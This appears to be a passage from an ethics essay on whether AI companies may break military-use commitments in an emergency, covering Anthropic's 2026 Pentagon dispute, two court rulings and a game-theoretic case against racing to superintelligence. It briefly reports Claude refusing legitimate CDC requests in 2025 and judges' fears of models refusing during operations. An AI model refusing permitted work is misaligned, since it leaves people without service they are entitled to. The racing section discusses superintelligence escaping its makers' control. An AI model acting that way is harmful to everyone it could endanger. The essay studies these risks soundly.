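Even then, a people under permanent foreign rule would be alive, whereas losing control of a superintelligent system, which is a danger in the same scenario, could kill everyone. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) cites the physicist Arthur Compton, who worried that the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere. He said it would be "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Anyone who agrees with Coady that lives and ways of life are different things has a reason to agree with Compton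 too. They should be wary of hurrying towards superintelligence to avoid domination, because that would increase the greater danger to reduce the lesser one.

### What else would help

A developer shows necessity only if the milder options fail. There are at least four.

Anthropic could work for the military and keep its limits. Michael Horowitz, who had run the Pentagon office that rewrote its policy on autonomous weapons in 2023, discussed Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* (2026) in early March. He said that Anthropic had met every government request and that, at least publicly, no request it would refuse was coming up. He described the dispute as a theoretical fight about future uses and who gets to decide. He also agreed that nobody should put Claude in a weapon and hope it hits the right target, since the military would use a specialised algorithm trained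 for the purpose. If so, Anthropic's limit on weapons barely hindered the military in the short term.

Forcing out the limits may have done the Pentagon more harm. Henry Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins, predicted on the same programme that the threat to treat an American company like Huawei would make other technology firms less willing to work with the Pentagon.

Anthropic's limit on surveillance protects Americans, so dropping it would do little to counter China. Emelia Probasco, who led the study of Chinese tenders, noted that China buys the same commercial data on Americans that the US government does. A law restricting the sale of that data would therefore protect Americans from both governments, which a contract with one of them cannot do.

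Another option is to restrict what China can buy. Probasco and her co-authors found signs that the Chinese military wants advanced American-designed chips and uses Chinese language models trained on American processors, and concluded that looser export controls would help it. Their centre, CSET, returned to the subject in April with *The National Security Case for Limiting China’s Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026). Companies cannot impose export controls, but they can campaign for them, and if Ahmed's forecast is right, the controls are already working.

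Developers have more direct control over their own security. Katzke and Futerman think a rival that stole a finished model could close the gap cheaply, and the House committees recommend sharing information about threats and penalizing companies that copy American models. A company that left its models easy to steal would struggle to argue that it had to break a promise in order to preserve the American lead.

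Probasco and her co-authors think binding commitments between the United States and China are unlikely, but they favour talks on AI that advises commanders, to reduce the chance of miscalculation. They also recommend ordinary military measures, such as deception and defences against Chinese sensors, which would not require any company to change its principles.

The government hasn't done all it could either. In its January strategy, the Pentagon said that moving too slowly was now a greater risk than moving imperfectly. According to The Cipher Brief, the budget did not match this, and Washington was cutting agencies and funding that would have made AI the priority it claimed to be. This weakens the claim that removing a company's limits was the only option left, though it doesn't prove that the danger is imaginary, because governments often neglect real dangers.

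Defenders of loosening commitments can reply that these measures are additions, not substitutes, and that a military may need the best models for purposes nobody has foreseen. This reply is somewhat persuasive against the broadest commitments. OpenAI's old ban on "military and warfare" left it unclear whether the company could help with defensive cybersecurity, so narrowing the ban was a sensible way to allow such work. The reply is much less persuasive against Anthropic's two limits, or as a defence of Google's decision to delete its whole list when it could have rewritten the ban on weapons.

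### Whether racing defeats itself

Katzke, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, and Futerman, of the University of Oxford, accept two assumptions of people who want the United States to race for superintelligence: that the first state to get it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman argue that these assumptions imply that racing is extremely dangerous.

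A race with China to build superintelligence could start a war. If American superintelligence would let the United States disable China's nuclear deterrent, China has a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres. The project's data centres, energy use and staff would make it hard to hide. If Chinese spies can steal the work, China keeps up and the race achieves little, but keeping them out gives China more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the states that fell behind regularly went to war.

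The winner might also lose control of its system. If AI improved gradually, rivals could keep pace, so a decisive advantage probably requires extremely fast improvement. That would leave little time to learn how to control the system, and competition would discourage anyone from slowing down. A system that could defeat superpowers' armies would also be a mortal threat to its makers if it escaped their control.

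Even if the United States avoided war and kept control of the system, the small group in charge of it would be stronger than Congress, the courts and the rest of the armed forces. Supporters of the race want to save liberal democracy from authoritarian rule, but winning could end democracy at home. Amodei has a similar fear, which is one reason he wants limits on domestic use.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by betraying the other whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back. They illustrate this with invented payoffs. If both states hold back, each gets 10, and if both race, each gets 1. A state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. (Their table, on the usual reading, swaps the 2 and the 0, but only this order fits their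 description.)

If the other state holds back with probability p, these payoffs make restraint worth 10p on average and racing worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better whenever p is above 1/9, so a state needs only about 11% confidence that its rival will hold back. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections need not be perfect.

However, this result depends on a state gaining little by racing alone. If the lone racer got 9 instead of 2, a state would need more than 50% confidence to choose restraint. If the lone racer got more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think the gain is small because racing risks war, loss of control and concentrated power, while Aschenbrenner thinks it is enormous. A reader's view of the game will therefore depend on how serious they think these three dangers are.

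The racers' best reply is an example from Katzke and Futerman themselves. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it and then either lose control of it or dominate the United States. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will build it, because that is the smaller risk.

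The example leaves out war and the loss of democracy at home. If each added six percentage points to the risk of a race, the total would be about 22%, and racing would be the worse choice. The example also assumes that domination is as bad as extinction, which Coady's distinction gives a reason to doubt. If domination were half as bad and China kept control of its system, the 20% risk would be no worse than the 10% risk, and this case for building would fail. These numbers are guesses, and small changes in them reverse the answer.

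Racers also doubt that China would keep an agreement. Katzke and Futerman reply that satellites could detect the huge data centres such a project needs, and that inspectors, whistleblowers and controls built into chips could help. They admit that verification would become harder if developers learned to train models across many scattered sites, or with far less computing power. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument published in AI Frontiers, proposes talks between the two governments, which might lead to an agency like the one that monitors nuclear energy.

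Katzke and Futerman do not object to military contracts in themselves. They distinguish a race for superintelligence from the wish to keep a general lead in technology, and a company that supplies an existing model for intelligence analysis need not be in any race. Yet the emergency argument relies mostly on the danger of superintelligence. A developer that appeals to this danger has to answer the charge that racing makes it worse, while one that says its contracts concern ordinary defence avoids the charge but can no longer claim an emergency.

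### Claude in the strikes on Iran

The American and Israeli campaign against Iran, which began at the end of February 2026, is the best test so far of what military use of these models achieves, but the public knows little about the models' role in it. Four days into the campaign, Probasco, who had served in the Navy, told ChinaTalk that every major US command uses the Maven Smart System, a platform that combines data for planning and targeting, and that the system includes Claude. Central Command, which covers the Middle East, has the most experience with the system, but she said she didn't know exactly how the command was using it.

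According to Probasco, much of what Maven does involves no AI, and AI is most useful for handling the volume of data and for chores such as the daily report. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, thought planners also need AI to put strikes together quickly. His own war games worried him because teams under pressure eventually accepted whatever the software recommended, which he called pressing the "I believe" button. Horowitz replied that training helps, and mentioned a draft study in which West Point cadets were less likely to overtrust a machine than similar members of the public.

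Public evidence shows that American commanders used software that included Claude. It doesn't show which targets Claude helped to choose, if any, whether it made the strikes more accurate, or whether it had any part in the strike on the school in Minab, so nobody can yet cite the campaign as proof that the technology saves or kills civilians.

The campaign bears on whether dropping the limits was necessary. Anthropic had kept both of its limits, and the military still had Claude in its planning software during one of its largest operations in years. A defender of the Pentagon could argue that the limits might have mattered in a longer or harder war. That is possible, but no one has produced an example of them mattering in this one.

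It is also unclear whether the campaign reduced the danger from China. Horowitz worried that defending the Gulf states was using up interceptors that the United States would need in the Pacific, and that Chinese planners were closely observing American air defences. Clark agreed but thought American forces had gained useful experience too. A developer that supplies a military to deter China cannot control whether the government uses the models for that purpose. Some of the benefit will go to other wars, which may or may not be justified but do not belong in an argument about the survival of democracies.

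### If someone else would do it anyway

Companies often say that if they refuse a military contract, a competitor will take it. If so, the case for refusing is weaker, but so is the case for accepting, because the military would be supplied either way.

Suppose dropping a commitment would cut the risk of lasting authoritarian domination by 2 percentage points, from 20% to 18%, if no other company could supply the same capability. If there is a 90% chance that a rival would supply it anyway, the company's decision makes a difference only in the remaining 10% of cases. The expected reduction in risk is then 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2 percentage points.

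Suppose the capability would also lead to 50 wrongful deaths. Refusing would prevent them only if no rival steps in, so the company can expect to prevent 50 × (1 − 0.9) = 5 deaths.

| Probability that a rival supplies the same | Risk removed by supplying | Wrongful deaths prevented by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 points | 50 |
| 50% | 1 point | 25 |
| 90% | 0.2 points | 5 |
| 100% | None | None |

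The ratio of benefit to harm is the same in every row where the decision makes a difference. A company therefore can't excuse its part in the harm by saying someone else would have caused it and still take full credit for the security. Critics also can't claim that one refusal would have saved all 50 people.

A company that breaks a promise does the same wrong whatever its rivals do. The more easily a rival could replace the company, the smaller the gain from breaking the promise. Refusing also has costs for the company itself, such as the government business that Anthropic lost. Those costs don't shrink as the company becomes easier to replace, but they are hard to present as a matter of national survival.

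Someone who believes in the emergency can answer that 0.2 points is still a 1 in 500 chance of preventing a permanent loss of freedom for hundreds of millions of people, which might well outweigh a promise to a company's staff. This is a good answer if the estimate is sound, but it is very hard to know whether an effect that small is positive at all. If supplying the capability also raised the risk of war or loss of control by 3 points, the same discount would reduce that increase to 0.3 points, and the company would make the world slightly more dangerous overall.

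The example also assumes that the rival's product is equally good. If the rival's product did only 80% as much to reduce the danger, the gain from supplying would be 2 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or 0.56 points. The most capable models are therefore the hardest to replace. For some months in 2026, a government that wanted what Mythos Preview could do may have had no other supplier, so almost all of the benefit and harm of supplying it would have resulted from the developer's decision.

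Whether 90% is realistic depends on the capability. OpenAI made its deal with the Pentagon on the day Trump ordered Anthropic out of federal systems, and by May at least seven other companies had agreements for classified work. Turner accepted that xAI would still have supplied its models if Google had insisted on his terms. But commanders still had Claude in Maven days after Trump's order, so replacing a supplier takes time. A delay during a war can matter.

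The chance that another company would replace one that refuses also depends on what the companies expect of one another. If four developers each sign because they think the other three will, each prediction comes true only because all four made it. If all four kept the same limit, a replacement would be less likely, so each refusal would prevent more harm and give up more security. OpenAI said in February that it had asked the government to offer every developer the same terms. Common terms would remove much of the pressure on each company to loosen its limits before the others did, but the companies could all settle on terms that were too loose.

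## Who is entitled to declare the emergency

In Walzer's theory, the person who overrides a moral prohibition in an emergency holds public office. He writes in the 2004 text of *Emergency ethics*, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that no government may leave a community's life at risk while any action, even an immoral one, could reduce the danger. "That is what political leaders are for," he adds. An AI company's chief executive who breaks a commitment because democracy is in danger holds no such office. Even if the executive is right that the danger is near and that breaking the commitment would help, he may not be the person who should decide.

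### Whether the licence comes with the office

Walzer's argument relies on role morality, the idea that some social roles carry duties and permissions that other people lack. A lawyer, for instance, owes her client the best defence even when impartial justice would require otherwise. Coady replies in his encyclopedia entry that roles get their moral force from general morality, which can therefore override them. He gives the case of a counsellor at the University of California at Berkeley whose client planned to kill his former girlfriend, Tarasoff. The counsellor broke confidentiality to tell the police, who investigated but took no further action, and the client killed Tarasoff. A court later held that the counsellor should also have warned her or her family.

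In that case, the duty to save a life overrode the duties of a role. Walzer's argument requires a role whose duties are strong enough to override the prohibition on killing the innocent. Coady thinks the argument works only if politics is unlike almost every other role, and he doubts that it is.

Neither side of this dispute supports an executive's claim to the licence. Walzer reserves it for political leaders, which running a company does not make anyone, and Coady denies that any role confers it. The executive could argue instead that anyone able to act against the danger may do so, but that would also cover the insurgents and desperate individuals on Coady's list of possible claimants. OpenAI says its duty is to all of humanity, but it gave itself that duty, and humanity has no way to dismiss the company.

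Most of what the developers did needs no licence of this kind, because private people sometimes break promises for good reasons and then answer for it. Google could decide on its own authority to let its staff down, though it would owe them something afterwards. But no company can decide that Americans should give up their protection from mass surveillance, because that protection does not belong to the company. The more the burden of an emergency measure falls on outsiders, the less a company's own judgment is enough to justify it.

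### What companies know and what they gain

Developers have a strong claim to be heard because they understand their models better than anyone else. Judge Rita Lin heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Pentagon, and her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the negotiations behind them. Between December 2025 and March 2026, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposed limits came from its knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations.

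This knowledge gives a developer authority on whether a model is reliable enough for a task. Developers also learn before outsiders how fast AI is improving, which helps them judge how near the danger is. But they have no special insight into what China's leaders intend or how well existing defences would work, and intelligence agencies know much more about both. Justifying a claim of emergency requires both technical and strategic knowledge, and the public has little access to either.

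Developers also stand to gain from concluding that there is an emergency, because it frees them from an awkward promise and lets them bid for military contracts. Walzer requires that a leader's sense of danger not be self-serving. An executive who profits from his conclusion is badly placed to check it, even if he is sincere.

Anthropic's claim that its models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons is easier to believe because it was costly to the company. On February 24, Hegseth told Anthropic what he would do if it refused his terms. Anthropic later estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. This doesn't prove the claim, because the quarrel may also have been good marketing, as The Intercept argues. A developer that cites an emergency and then signs a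 contract bears no such cost, so its claim needs support from someone with no stake in the deal.

### The argument against a private veto

Amy Zegart, a foreign policy scholar at the Hoover Institution, criticised Anthropic on February 27, the day the government acted against it. *Should People Be Free To Deal with the Department of War?*, by the economist David Henderson, quotes her asking whether a company "elected by nobody, with its own normative agenda" and with investors and customers around the world should dictate conditions for protecting American lives. She thought the company's stance gave one billionaire an extraordinary say in national defence. She accepted that the political system often works slowly and poorly, but called that "democracy in action".

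Zegart's point about investors has some merit, since Anthropic has taken Gulf money. But OpenAI and xAI, which accepted the Pentagon's terms, have taken Gulf money too, so the same worry applies to them.

Amodei has compared advances in AI to nuclear weapons, and Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, infers that a company building something so powerful could come to rival the US military. He thinks no government would tolerate that, so Anthropic had to accept a subservient position or expect the government to try to destroy it. Rob Wiblin (2026), in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, an episode for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, replies that this may predict how states behave but does not make the behaviour acceptable. He also doubts that it explains what the Pentagon did, because a government that feared private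 nuclear weapons would have dealt with the whole industry and asked Congress for laws, whereas this one punished a single company and offered its competitors looser terms.

Thompson's argument resembles the realism of E. H. Carr, and so leaves open who is entitled to decide. A similar moral argument is that nobody should hold enormous power unchecked. That is a good reason to regulate every developer, but not to punish the one that refused two uses, since a company that accepts the Pentagon's terms is just as powerful.

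Palmer Luckey, the founder of the military contractor Anduril, argues that even a term such as "you cannot target innocent civilians" requires someone to judge who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting. Putting the term in a contract gives the supplier a say in those judgments, which Luckey thinks belong to elected leaders. Wiblin accepts that this could be a reasonable ground for the government to end the contract and find an easier supplier. But he denies that democracy requires private people to supply their products for any purpose and on any terms the government chooses. He adds that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome such limits, because they would also bind a less scrupulous successor.

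Sam Altman has also appealed to the democratic process in defending OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. That appeal explains why OpenAI accepted use of its models for "all lawful purposes" and tied its limits to the law. But a company that left everything to elected officials would not need to publish its own red lines, keep its models in the cloud or insist on running its own safety filters, as OpenAI did. OpenAI seems to agree with Anthropic that a supplier may set some conditions, but to disagree about which ones and how to enforce them.

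David Henderson thinks Zegart misdescribes what Anthropic did. The company stated its own limits, he argues, and left the Pentagon free to go elsewhere, which it did at once by turning to OpenAI. He compares Anthropic to someone who considers joining the army but worries about how it will use him. Nobody elected that person either, and he is free not to join. Henderson thinks this freedom makes a government more accountable, sometimes more effectively than elections do, because a government that cannot find enough volunteers cannot fight its war. He recalls an old joke about a voter who was told that the United States would bomb North Vietnam if he voted for Goldwater. The man voted for Goldwater, who lost, and the United States bombed North Vietnam anyway.

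The comparison with a recruit is partly right, but an army may find a company with the best model harder to replace than a reluctant recruit. Anthropic was also already under contract, and a soldier who has enlisted cannot choose his orders. But Anthropic's limits were in the contract from the start, so it was more like someone who enlists on the agreed condition that he will serve only as a medic. If the army later wants him to carry a rifle, he can hold it to the agreement without deserting.

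### Declining, setting terms and overruling

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The word "veto" covers several things a supplier might do, which require different kinds of authority.

| What the supplier does | Example | What the government can still do | Authority the supplier needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines the work | Google's withdrawal from the drone-swarm contest | Hire someone else | None beyond any seller's |
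| Agrees limits in the contract | Anthropic's two limits | Reject the terms or renegotiate them | The government's consent |
| Keeps technical control during use | OpenAI's own safety filters | Depends on the terms and on how fast it can switch | The government's informed consent, given in advance |
| Secretly alters the system | What the Pentagon said it feared from Anthropic | Nothing until it finds out | No contract could give it |

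In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Joel Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when the vendor of a critical system "reserves control over lawful military uses". This is a fair objection to a vendor keeping technical control, but a weaker one to limits in a contract, because those bind the government only if it signs.

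On the facts in Judge Lin's order, Anthropic belongs in the second row. The company could not see what the department asked Claude, and could not alter or shut down a model once the department had it. Its limits were purely contractual. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. If so, an officer might have had to wait for the company's permission during an operation, which is much closer to a veto. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond the usage limits.

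According to the companies' published accounts, OpenAI kept more technical control than Anthropic ever had, because it runs its own filters and keeps its staff involved. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI and excluded Anthropic, so technical control is very unlikely to have been its main objection to Anthropic. It is not public whether OpenAI's filters can block a request on the classified network.

A supplier also needs a better reason to stop than it needed to decline, just as a surgeon who may turn down a patient may not walk out halfway through the operation. Commanders were using software that included Claude when the Iran campaign began, and withdrawing it that week would have interfered with operations whatever Anthropic's contract allowed. Amodei offered to keep supplying the models during the changeover, and Wiblin notes that the contract did not let Anthropic cut the military off suddenly.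 A company needs no public authority to refuse new terms while honouring old ones, but it would need a very strong justification to abandon a customer in the middle of a war.

### The government as judge in its own case

Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints. Unlike the companies, an elected government has a mandate to protect the country and voters who can remove it. However, the department that says national security requires unrestricted use of a model is also the one that wants that use.

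Walzer doubts terrorists who claim to have no alternative. He calls this excuse "a pretence" and says that terror is a last resort only "for the sake of the excuse". Coady points out that Walzer does not show similar doubt when governments make the same claim. Officials are as capable as insurgents of overlooking alternatives they dislike, so there is no obvious reason for the difference.

Congress has written some of this suspicion into law. One of the two laws Hegseth used lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. He must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that the step is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain the risk to congressional committees. These conditions cover part of the emergency test, since the official must show that the act is necessary and answer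 to someone else for it.

Judge Lin found that the department had met the requirements poorly. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions online. Neither the memorandum nor the letters to Congress described any less intrusive measure the department had considered. Two days after Michael wrote that Anthropic was an unacceptable threat to national security, he emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here". By April, senior officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. Lin thought that none of this was consistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

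### Two courts and one dispute

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that challenges under one of the laws, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, can go only to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

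| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Judge Rita Lin, federal district court | Judges Katsas, Rao and Henderson, D.C. Circuit |
| Early order | March 26: blocked the government's measures | April 8: refused to suspend the designation |
| Ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on almost every claim | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Next step | The government's appeal against the March order was on hold until the Washington court ruled | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13 |

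Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and exceeded its legal authority. Her ruling does not require the military to use Claude. She wrote that the department is free to choose its own supplier, but that the wider penalties broke the law.

The Washington judges were more deferential from the start. In April, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), they refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the department obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry of the same name. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the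 May hearing Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth. Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen Henderson said she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

In the September ruling, Katsas, joined by Rao, agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the passage. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the department awarded it a contract in 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay. The department acted only when Anthropic refused a contract term that the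 department considered essential.

Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much the same history. The limits had been in Anthropic's terms for two years, during which the department gave the company a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. The record contained no mention of a supply chain risk until the quarrel became public, and Michael complained in his memorandum that Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

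The timeline cannot settle this, because Amodei's final refusal was also a public statement. Michael's memorandum gives both the contract terms and the publicity as reasons. The courts' legal tests therefore mattered a great deal. Lin asked whether speech was a substantial motive, then required the government to prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech. Katsas asked whether speech had caused the exclusion. Katsas's account explains well why the department stopped buying from Anthropic, but not why Hegseth also announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. That measure was before Lin, who struck it down.

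The law in the Washington case defines a supply chain risk with verbs such as "sabotage", "deny" and "manipulate". Anthropic argued that they all imply bad intent. According to CCIA, the majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" as declining to grant it, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Henderson thought Congress had been worried about "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She warned that on the majority's reading, any contractor that can and will enforce a restriction the department thinks unreasonable would be a definite threat.

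Her objection seems ethically right, whatever the correct reading of the law. The majority's definition treats a supplier that openly negotiates a limit much like one that secretly sabotages its product. If enforcing an agreed term counts as manipulation, a company can avoid the label only by declining the work or accepting every term.

The majority had a real danger in mind. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Models do sometimes refuse legitimate requests. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US public health agency, the CDC, until Anthropic helped fix the problem. But the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so this danger would be a reason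 to test every supplier's models.

Neither law normally lets an official act entirely on his own word, but the Pentagon claimed the matter was too urgent to wait for Anthropic's response. Samuel Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the Washington court held that excluding Anthropic immediately on those grounds was lawful. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the majority reasoned that the secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of a new technology. Lin, however, found that the government had shown no urgency that could excuse acting before Anthropic had a chance to respond. Her view fits the facts better, since Hegseth's own order kept Claude in use for up to six months, which suggests the department had time to hear from Anthropic first.

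Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, it argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Anthropic also warns that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Kevin Frazier (2026) criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

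On November 20, the court had still not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse expected it to, because since 2018 it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases. As of early December, the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 act, while Lin's ruling blocks the other designation, along with the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. Wiblin had hoped in March that a victory for Anthropic would protect the whole industry from this kind of pressure, but for now the appeals court's ruling makes that protection less likely.

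Courts can check whether an official followed the law and gave his real reason, but they are much less willing to decide whether the danger is real. Neither court ruled on how close China is or whether an unrestricted Claude would make anyone safer. Judges can therefore sometimes stop a false declaration of emergency, but they cannot declare a real emergency themselves.

### Congress and the people who build the models

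Congress has the best claim to declare an emergency that would bind companies. It is elected, it can hear classified evidence, and it can make the same rule for every supplier. It has already given the president a tool for this purpose, the Defense Production Act. Hegseth threatened to use the Act but instead called Anthropic a danger. Using it would have required the government to argue openly that Claude was essential to national security, and Anthropic could then have challenged that claim.

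Legislatures are slow, and members of the president's party may not want to question his claims. But speed matters less here than in Walzer's cases. Google deleted its list in February 2025, and a danger that lasts for years leaves time for hearings and a vote.

People who want Congress to regulate AI are sometimes accused of inconsistency when they object to the Pentagon's pressure. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that everyone who had favoured government control of AI now opposed it. Wiblin answers that someone can believe a decision belongs to a public body and still object to what that body decides. For example, someone who wants the fire chief to be able to close streets can still object if he closes them to collect bribes.

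The developers' staff have a narrower claim to declare the emergency. Google made its 2018 commitment in response to its employees, so they can release the company from what it owes them. Staff also know the technology. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, although their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. In California, 38 employees of major AI companies told the court that the government's measures would discourage professional debate about AI's dangers. A staff vote could show whether the people who see the evidence believe there is an emergency. But many employees own shares in their companies, and nobody has chosen them to speak for the country.

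Former officials have less to gain. The Washington docket lists briefs supporting Anthropic from former heads of the armed services and retired senior officers, former national security officials, and 149 former judges. These signatories volunteered, so they are not a random sample of their professions. But the retired military leaders and former national security officials have done this work themselves, and their briefs make it hard to dismiss support for Anthropic's position as mere ignorance of military needs.

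### What the public wants and what it would owe

Wiblin reports a poll by YouGov and The Economist in which Americans who thought companies should be able to limit military use of AI outnumbered those who thought the military should be able to use it without restriction by almost two to one. He gives no sample size or percentages, so a large share of respondents may have had no opinion. The question was also about restrictions in general, and someone could favour them but still want them lifted in a real emergency.

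The poll weakens the argument that a company defies the public by setting limits. But it can't give a company a mandate, because people can't use a poll to hold anyone to account. If the next poll went the other way, Anthropic's reasons for refusing to help with mass surveillance would be just as good. A majority in the United States also can't give permission on behalf of foreigners, who have no vote there and may be the people a faulty weapon kills.

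If leaders do wrong on behalf of a democracy, its citizens may share the guilt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists whether they do as one of the main questions about dirty hands. Walzer's story of a candidate's deal with a ward boss suggests that they do, since it would be strange if the candidate alone were guilty of a bargain his supporters had hoped for. De Wijze's view that citizens as well as leaders owe the victims restitution follows naturally from shared guilt, and a democracy could pay it out of taxes.

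Citizens do not share the guilt equally. Someone who supported the measure, knowing what it involved, bears some of it, while someone who voted and protested against the measure does not, though she may still have to help pay for the amends, as she helps repay public debts she opposed. Secrecy also reduces a citizen's share, because people cannot consent to what officials and companies hide from them. Voters did not know the terms of the 2025 military contracts for more than a year, so those who kept the terms secret bear more of the responsibility.

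Citizens share even less in what a company decides alone, because they didn't choose its executives and can't remove them. The guilt stays with the directors and perhaps with shareholders who knowingly profit. An executive who leaves the decision to an elected government can fairly say that voters share responsibility for how that government uses his product. But by February 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google had all loosened their commitments on their own, with no say from voters. According to Judge Lin's order, the Pentagon didn't tell Anthropic to accept all lawful uses until that autumn.

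## How emergency reasoning has been abused and why exceptions widen

Someone entitled to declare an emergency can still declare a false one, or prolong a real one after the danger has passed. On August 4, 1914, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told the Reichstag that German troops had entered neutral Belgium. He said that "necessity knows no law", but admitted that Germany was breaking international law and promised to repair the wrong once it had achieved its military aims. This was the kind of frank admission expected of a leader with dirty hands, but Walzer, who discusses the speech in *Just and Unjust Wars*, rejects the plea because Germany's survival was not at stake and the march through Belgium was only the quickest way to beat France.

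The next four emergencies came later and were harder to dismiss, because the danger was real at first or well-informed people believed it was. In each case, the emergency measures lasted longer than the danger or belief that had justified them.

### German cities after 1942

Britain began bombing whole cities when it faced defeat and had no other way to attack Germany. Walzer thinks this reason no longer applied by July 1942. Bomber crews received the order to aim at city centres in November 1940, so if Coady is right that the danger of invasion had ended that summer, the reason no longer applied when the exception began.

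Walzer observes that from 1942, as the danger receded, defenders of the bombing talked less about whether Britain would win than about how soon and with what losses. A country can use this argument until the last day of a war, even after it no longer fears defeat.

Those in charge had reasons to doubt the policy even on these terms. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, calculated in 1942 that bombing could make a third of the German population homeless by 1943, but a group of scientists sharply attacked his figures at the time. Crews also became much better at finding specific targets, and Walzer reports that many experts think the war might have ended sooner if the bombers had concentrated on targets such as oil refineries. As late as 1944, opinion surveys found that most British people believed the air force was attacking only military targets.

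In February 1945 British and American bombers destroyed much of Dresden and killed about 25,000 people, according to the military historian Tami Davis Biddle in *Sifting Dresden's Ashes* (2005). The historian Richard Overy recounts in *The Post-War Debate* that Churchill had pressed the Air Ministry in January to attack cities in eastern Germany. In a minute to General Ismay on 28 March, Churchill (1945) asked for a review of bombing "simply for the sake of increasing the terror, though under other pretexts", partly because the Allies would otherwise take over "an utterly ruined land". Arthur Harris of Bomber Command answered that such attacks were justified to the extent that they shortened the war. Churchill withdrew the minute and sent a milder one. By then the bombing of cities had continued for more than two and a half years after the end of what Walzer considered the emergency.

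### The atomic bomb without a German rival

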